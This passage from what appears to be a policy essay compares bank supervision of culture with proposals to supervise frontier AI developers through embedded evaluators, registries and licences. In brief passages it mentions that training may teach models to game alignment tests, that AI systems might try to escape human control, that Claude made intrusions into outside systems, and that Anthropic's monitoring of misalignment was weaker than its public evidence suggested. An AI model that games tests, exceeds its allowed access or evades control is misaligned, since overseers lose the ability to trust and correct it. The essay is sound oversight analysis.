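Measuring something narrower seems more promising. Gully advised supervisors to choose very specific aspects of culture and define them tightly. A supervisor could ask how many of the problems that caused losses last year junior staff had known about beforehand, and how long each took to reach someone who could act. Those numbers would measure only part of a bank's culture, but it is the part Dudley cared about most, and they would be harder for a bank to fake than a statement of values.

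There is also some evidence that examiners' ratings of a bank's management help to predict the bank's later risk and performance. Barr (2025), in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, cites a working paper with this finding from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The ratings cover governance and controls as well as culture, so the finding supports culture supervision only indirectly.

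### The American turn to financial risk

Since late 2025, US regulators have told examiners to concentrate on threats to a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve issued new operating principles in October 2025 and replaced them in April 2026 with a fuller version, which Guynn and Williams set out in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026). The April version limits when examiners may issue a matter requiring attention, a formal finding that a bank must correct something. They may issue one on safety grounds only if a deficiency has significantly harmed the bank's financial condition or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to it. An enforcement action for unsafe practices requires an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, where "abnormal" means substantially more than significant. Examiners may no longer give the rating for management extra weight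 in a bank's overall score.

The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, put a similar standard into a binding rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. Under their rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a formal finding requires either an actual violation of a banking law or an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them or to threaten the deposit insurance fund. The Fed did not join the rule, as Crowell & Moring note in *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

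If an examiner at the OCC finds that a bank's staff are afraid to report problems, but cannot connect that fear to a broken law or a material financial risk, the examiner can only make a "supervisory observation". The bank does not have to act on the observation or show it to the board. The examiner cannot demand a plan or track whether the bank changes anything, and cannot turn the observation into a formal finding just because the bank has repeatedly ignored it. The agencies may still consider the underlying facts when rating the bank.

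Examiners can still issue findings about harm to customers if the bank has broken a law. The large exception is federal consumer financial law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The OCC and FDIC will not issue findings for breaches of it at those banks, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is responsible for it. According to Barr, the bureau had recently said it would seek no funding for the foreseeable future. The Fed would also find it harder to impose another cap like Wells Fargo's for weak governance alone, since Wells Fargo was never close to failing.

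The agencies' draft rule would have applied the new test to individual bankers as well as banks. They dropped that part because one person can rarely do material harm to a large bank's finances. Under the test, a banker could therefore have misbehaved at a large bank without penalty, moved to a smaller one and done it again, a problem Dudley would recognise.

Regulators justify the change mainly on the grounds that examiners have limited attention. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, blames an "ever-expanding scope of unfocused activities" for examiners' failure to act on the interest-rate and liquidity risks that destroyed Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. In *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, Bowman (2026) also complains that supervision drifted towards subjective and politicised issues. The OCC expects the rule to save banks more than $100 million a year. It admits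 that narrower findings could delay the discovery of some risks, but thinks this unlikely. The FDIC's chairman said the agency had closed or was closing "a large majority of outstanding supervisory criticisms" because they did not meet the new standards, according to Banking Dive.

Barr, a Fed governor and Bowman's predecessor as vice chair, replies that weak management usually shows up as inconsistent processes, unclear responsibility and concerns that never reach the top before it affects a bank's capital. Examiners who must wait until such weaknesses make a financial loss probable will often act too late. Barr also objected to a planned 30% cut in the Fed Board's supervision staff by the end of 2026.

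Charles Randell, a former chair of the FCA, wants supervisors to put culture at the centre of their work. In *Supervisors on Supervision* (2025), he argues that conduct problems are often early signs of fatal financial problems, and gives as examples Credit Suisse and the British banks that mis-sold payment protection insurance (PPI). Starling, which published the piece, sells culture-risk services to financial firms and would benefit if supervisors agreed. The PPI example only weakly supports his argument. Some banks that sold the insurance needed a state rescue in 2008, but Barclays and HSBC also sold it and did not, which suggests that bad conduct, even if it is a warning sign, is an unreliable one.

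Randell concedes that supervisors lack a common method. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, mentions culture 12 times in its 2024 principles without explaining how to assess it. Randell wants banks and supervisors to develop a framework together, with evidence that others can review and banks can challenge. The proposal partly answers Bowman's complaint about subjectivity, but nobody has yet shown that such a framework would work.

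Bowman and Randell both use Silicon Valley Bank as evidence. Bowman thinks examiners looked at too many things, while Randell thinks supervisors had cultural failings of their own. The bank's exposure to rising interest rates was visible in its accounts, so examiners could find it without assessing the bank's culture, which supports Bowman's view. But a narrower list of risks does not make a hesitant supervisor act sooner. Bowman's argument is also about protecting banks from failure, so it is weaker where the main worry is harm to other people, as with PPI or a dangerous AI model. An AI developer could do serious harm while its finances were sound.

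### Dudley's tools at an AI developer

Staff at frontier AI developers receive much of their pay in equity and often move between a few firms. Both facts affect how well Dudley's tools would work there.

The staff survey transfers most easily to AI developers. An outside body could ask employees at every developer whether they had seen a safety problem in the past year, whether they reported it, and what happened next. Questions about events are better than questions about attitudes. OpenAI's expert testers, for example, might well have agreed that the company welcomed concerns, even though it overrode the ones they raised about GPT-4o.

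Comparisons would be rough with only a handful of developers, and publishing results by team would give the members of a 15-person safety team little anonymity. Employees with equity would also have a reason to answer favorably if they expected a bad result to leak and lower the share price. The survey body could report small teams' answers to the supervisor alone and interview a sample of staff afterwards. It could also survey people who had recently left, which would be useful because people in the industry change jobs so often.

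The bond would be much weaker at an AI developer than at a bank unless it were very large. If a manager held $20 million in shares and $1 million in deferred debt, a hurried launch that raised the share price by 10% would earn the manager $2 million, twice the value of the bond. To make the bond large enough, a developer would have to replace much of the equity with debt, and employees who joined for the equity would probably leave for a competitor that still offered it. All the leading developers would therefore need to adopt the bond together, most likely because a law required it.

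The bond also needs a fine to trigger it, so, like the duty of responsibility, it would do little until developers had more rules to break. A decade may also be the wrong period. It suits frauds that emerge slowly, but the GPT-4o problems surfaced within days, and a forfeited bonus would hardly matter after a catastrophe. Dudley's design handles job moves fairly well. He suggested in a footnote that firms might let the debt continue to vest after an employee leaves, so that it would not trap people in their jobs, while keeping it at risk of forfeiture. A researcher who moved to another developer could still lose money if the work left behind proved unsafe, unless the new employer agreed to cover the loss.

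Because the industry is so small, a registry would be powerful and therefore dangerous. Researchers earn far more at a frontier developer than they could in most other jobs, and an entry that put off four or five employers could end a career. Decades of rules and cases help define misconduct in finance, but AI has few agreed standards, and the employer would write the entry. If a company dismissed an engineer for sharing confidential documents about a safety problem with a regulator, it could record the dismissal as a breach of confidentiality, and every other developer would see it.

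The right to challenge an entry, which Dudley proposed, would help, but the engineer might be out of work for months while waiting for a decision. A safer registry would cover a short list of offences, such as falsifying test results or disabling a required safeguard, and would exclude anything connected with reporting a danger. An independent body would need to confirm the facts before other companies could see the entry. This registry would catch fewer people than Dudley's, and it would do little about managers who launch a model despite a warning, since that is usually a judgement rather than an offence.

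## Proposals to supervise AI developers, the existing rules and the objections

Someone with the power to act on the results would need to run Dudley's survey and registry at AI developers. Examiners do this work at banks. AI developers invite outside evaluators in voluntarily, and the growing number of laws that apply to them mostly require them to publish documents.

Peter Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that governments should supervise these companies much as they supervise banks. Officials could demand internal documents, sit in on meetings and question employees at every level. They could also choose how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a launch or, in an extreme case, revoking a licence.

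The argument depends on how uncertain the risks are. Legislators who write detailed rules today have to guess which dangers will matter, and the technology may change before the rules take effect. Supervisors can spend a few years learning, pass good practices from one developer to another, and become stricter if they find something alarming. They would also see models that a company uses internally but has not released.

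Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation would achieve their aim, the aim outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the aim. The last condition seems the hardest to meet for AI, because officials would have to be able to recognise dangerous practices.

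Continuous supervision by a team that studies a single firm is expensive, and few industries apart from banking and nuclear power have it. It makes most sense when firms are likely to game fixed reporting requirements, when outsiders cannot understand a firm from its periodic reports, and when safety can deteriorate between inspections. The potential harm also has to be large enough to justify the cost, and the firms few enough for each to have its own team. Frontier AI developers are clearly few enough and too complex to understand from periodic reports, and their safety can clearly deteriorate between inspections. There is less evidence that they would game reporting requirements, though they certainly have enough money at stake to be tempted.

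In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. If three to six American companies are at the AI frontier, teams of the same size would need 45 to 120 people in total. Paying them would not be a serious obstacle, but finding that many qualified people who do not already work for a developer might be.

### Officials, an industry body or outside evaluators

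Mark Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes an industry body to supervise AI developers. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the supervision of a government agency. Every frontier developer would have to obey the new body's rules. Its staff would audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests even if a company used them only internally.

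Thomas thinks a private body could pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would never let a government agency do. At that salary, the 45 to 120 supervisors would cost $45 million to $120 million a year. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten its budget. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board. The government agency could reject the body's rules, or write its own if the body stalled.

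Some people would prefer the US government to send private evaluators into the companies. The evaluators would stay there permanently, reading logs, following internal chat channels, asking executives for meetings and investigating incidents. They would have no power to order changes, but they could alert an official who did. Supporters argue that evaluators already have the expertise and the trust of developers' staff, and that they would intrude less than government officials. The government could arrange this quickly without a new law by telling the companies what it wanted. However, the White House could also end such an informal arrangement with a phone call.

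Of these proposals, permanent evaluators come closest to examining culture, because someone who spends months among the staff can see whether they raise concerns and what happens when they do. Wills's supervisors would have the powers to do the same, and could question junior staff as the FCA did in 2019, but Wills presents those powers mainly as a way to learn about risks. Thomas's body would examine models and processes. The part of that proposal closest to culture is a committee of safety officers from all the developers, with direct access to the board. Officers who sign off safety tests might need a licence from the body, which would make them personally accountable, much like senior managers at British banks.

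A voluntary version of the evaluators' plan already exists. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised ongoing access for outside evaluators and cited supervisors embedded in banks as a precedent. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

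SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The staffing could improve, but the lack of authority is a basic difference from banking, where a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

OpenAI's example shows how loosely a company can interpret a voluntary promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge in September, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

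### What confidential access revealed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of what supervisors might gain from seeing non-public material. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report.

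Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, not because of the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Confidential access therefore did not change the overall rating, but it did change the reasons for believing it. This matters because later models will be capable enough to do such harm, and the monitoring may still be weak.

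Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

A later METR team had much wider access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

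Bank examiners also keep most of what they learn secret, but they can order a bank to correct a problem they are not allowed to describe in public. METR can only publish its conclusions and hope that Anthropic or someone else acts on them.

### What the rules already require

The European Union has the only rules that address developers' culture at all directly. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks companies that sign it to promote "a healthy risk culture" among the people responsible for managing the most serious risks. The code lists examples of what this might look like:

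- leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff
- staff can challenge decisions about risk
- incentives and independence discourage people from taking excessive risks
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports
- the company reminds workers every year of its whistleblower policy, and does not retaliate against those who inform the authorities

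A bank supervisor would recognise nearly everything on this list, and the survey resembles Dudley's. But the items are only examples, and a company can write, run and interpret its own survey, so some companies would probably ask easy questions.

The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signing is one way for a company to show that it complies with the duties the code covers, which are binding under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand documents and test models, so it could ask a signatory for its survey results, but it would have trouble fining a company merely because staff were afraid to speak up.

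American state laws focus on documents and reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from January 2027, but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explain in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

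California's whistleblower rules come closest to addressing safety culture. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally and update them monthly on the report's progress. The protection mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on a product team who noticed a problem might not be protected.

A framework also binds a company only to what it chose to write. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts how a critic, Nathan Calvin, accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A supervisor could have asked for the reasons before the change, whereas under a publication rule the public mainly learns that the text has changed.

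Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go furthest towards bank-style supervision by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.

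British bank regulators could oversee some AI companies under powers they have had since January 2025. These powers cover "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, once the Treasury designates them. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury had not designated any suppliers when the committee reported. The regime is meant to keep services running for banks, so its supervisors would be much more concerned about an outage at an AI company than about a reliable model that helped someone build a weapon.

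### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the interests of the firms they oversee, is a particular danger for supervisors because they spend years with the same firm and make many of their decisions in private. The New York Fed is the best-known example. In 2009 Dudley asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its examiners had done so little about the risks that led to the crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen employees and described an institution that deferred to banks and whose staff were afraid to contradict their bosses.

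The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it placed at Goldman Sachs in 2011. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her managers pressed her to soften the finding, and the New York Fed dismissed her after about seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In the excerpts that ProPublica and *This American Life* released in September 2014, officials worried about a Goldman deal and then raised it with the bank rather timidly. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed Segarra over her findings, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

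It is hard to tell from one examiner's recordings how common this was. But the events took place after Beim had diagnosed the problem, at the institution that had requested the diagnosis and would soon press banks to improve their own culture. An accurate report was evidently not enough to change how examiners behaved.

Bank supervisors have since relied more on structural remedies for capture. They move examiners to a different bank every few years, compare the same practice across several banks at once, and have examiners review one another's conclusions. US law also makes senior examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they oversaw. These measures don't show that capture has ended, because lenient decisions are mostly confidential.

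Some remedies would transfer well to AI. Because there are so few frontier developers, a supervisor could examine in a single exercise how all of them isolate their cyberattack tests. Waiting periods would transfer less well. A bank examiner barred from one bank for a year can work at hundreds of others, but an AI specialist barred from all the frontier developers would give up most of the best-paid jobs in the field, so many good candidates would probably refuse the post.

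METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. It would be hard to find many evaluators without similar ties. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, which would remove one conflict of interest but not those created by friendship or the hope of a future job.

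Wills acknowledges the danger of capture but thinks careful design can contain it. Keeping supervisors off-site has its own drawback, because they would depend even more on what the company chooses to report. Still, Gyges's criticism of METR would apply almost as strongly to a public agency that recruited the same people.

### Supervising safety without an agreed measure

Prudential supervisors can at least compare a bank's capital with a required minimum. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report their models' results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore worries that people are discussing how to audit safety claims before anyone knows how to make claims that an auditor could check.

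In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff to argue that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and thought the survey was weak evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were badly framed. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

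However, supervisors can check many things without measuring safety as a whole, such as whether a safeguard was switched on. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that for eleven months the filters meant to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons had not run on some conversations with contractors, about 133 million of them according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A supervisor could recognize this as a failure without a theory of alignment. A supervisor interested in culture would then ask whether anyone had suspected the problem earlier, and whom they had told.

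A company could pass such checks by running every safeguard it had promised and still train a dangerous model if those safeguards were the wrong ones.

### Licences and political discretion

A bank needs official permission to operate, and much of a supervisor's influence comes from the bank knowing it could lose that permission. American AI developers need no such permission. Wills would introduce a similar requirement by banning companies from training models above a certain size unless they submitted to supervision.

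That would give supervisors a formal threat they could rarely carry out against a company whose models millions of people and businesses rely on. Bank regulators have the same difficulty with the largest banks. Smaller penalties are more credible, such as delaying one model or limiting the company's growth, as the Fed did with Wells Fargo. Thomas's licences for safety officers would also help, because a regulator can withdraw one person's licence without shutting down a service.

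The US government has already blocked an AI model, even though it has no licensing system. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas reports that the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Developers were therefore subject to officials' discretion, with no published standard or regular way to appeal.

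This weakens the argument that supervision would introduce arbitrary power, but it also shows why people fear it. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a hostile administration could use a supervisor to punish a company for its politics, and a friendly one could tell the supervisor to ignore problems. Thomas proposes an industry body whose board the president cannot dismiss. The government agency overseeing it would still answer to the president, so Thomas would require that agency to give reasons for changing the body's rules and let courts review them.

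US bank regulators have recently limited examiners' discretion by tying formal findings more closely to financial harm. Applying that standard to AI would make supervision more predictable, but it would exclude most of what a culture supervisor looks for. Requiring supervisors to put their findings and evidence in writing, and letting the company appeal, seems a better safeguard. This would slow supervisors down, so they would also need the power to pause a launch for a few days while they write up their findings.

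### Harm that may be irreversible

Bank supervision is a worrying model for overseeing AI developers because it has improved largely in response to scandals. Banks could repay PPI customers, and regulators had years to study what had gone wrong and try again. With AI, the first failure could be the worst, and a catastrophe might leave no way to compensate victims or try again.

Supporters of supervision can reply that AI already produces useful near misses. Claude's intrusions into outside systems and the inactive weapons filters gave their developer a chance to correct faults before something worse happened. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after a series of incidents in 2026. Supervisors with access to every developer could collect such cases, including unpublished ones, and make sure that after an accident at one company, the others checked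 for the same fault.

This depends on staff reporting near misses, so there is good reason to examine culture as well as models. It also assumes that a catastrophe would resemble earlier incidents. If a catastrophe might be different, supervisors would sometimes have to delay a model on suspicion alone. They would need the most discretion in these cases, even though they would have little evidence to justify using it.
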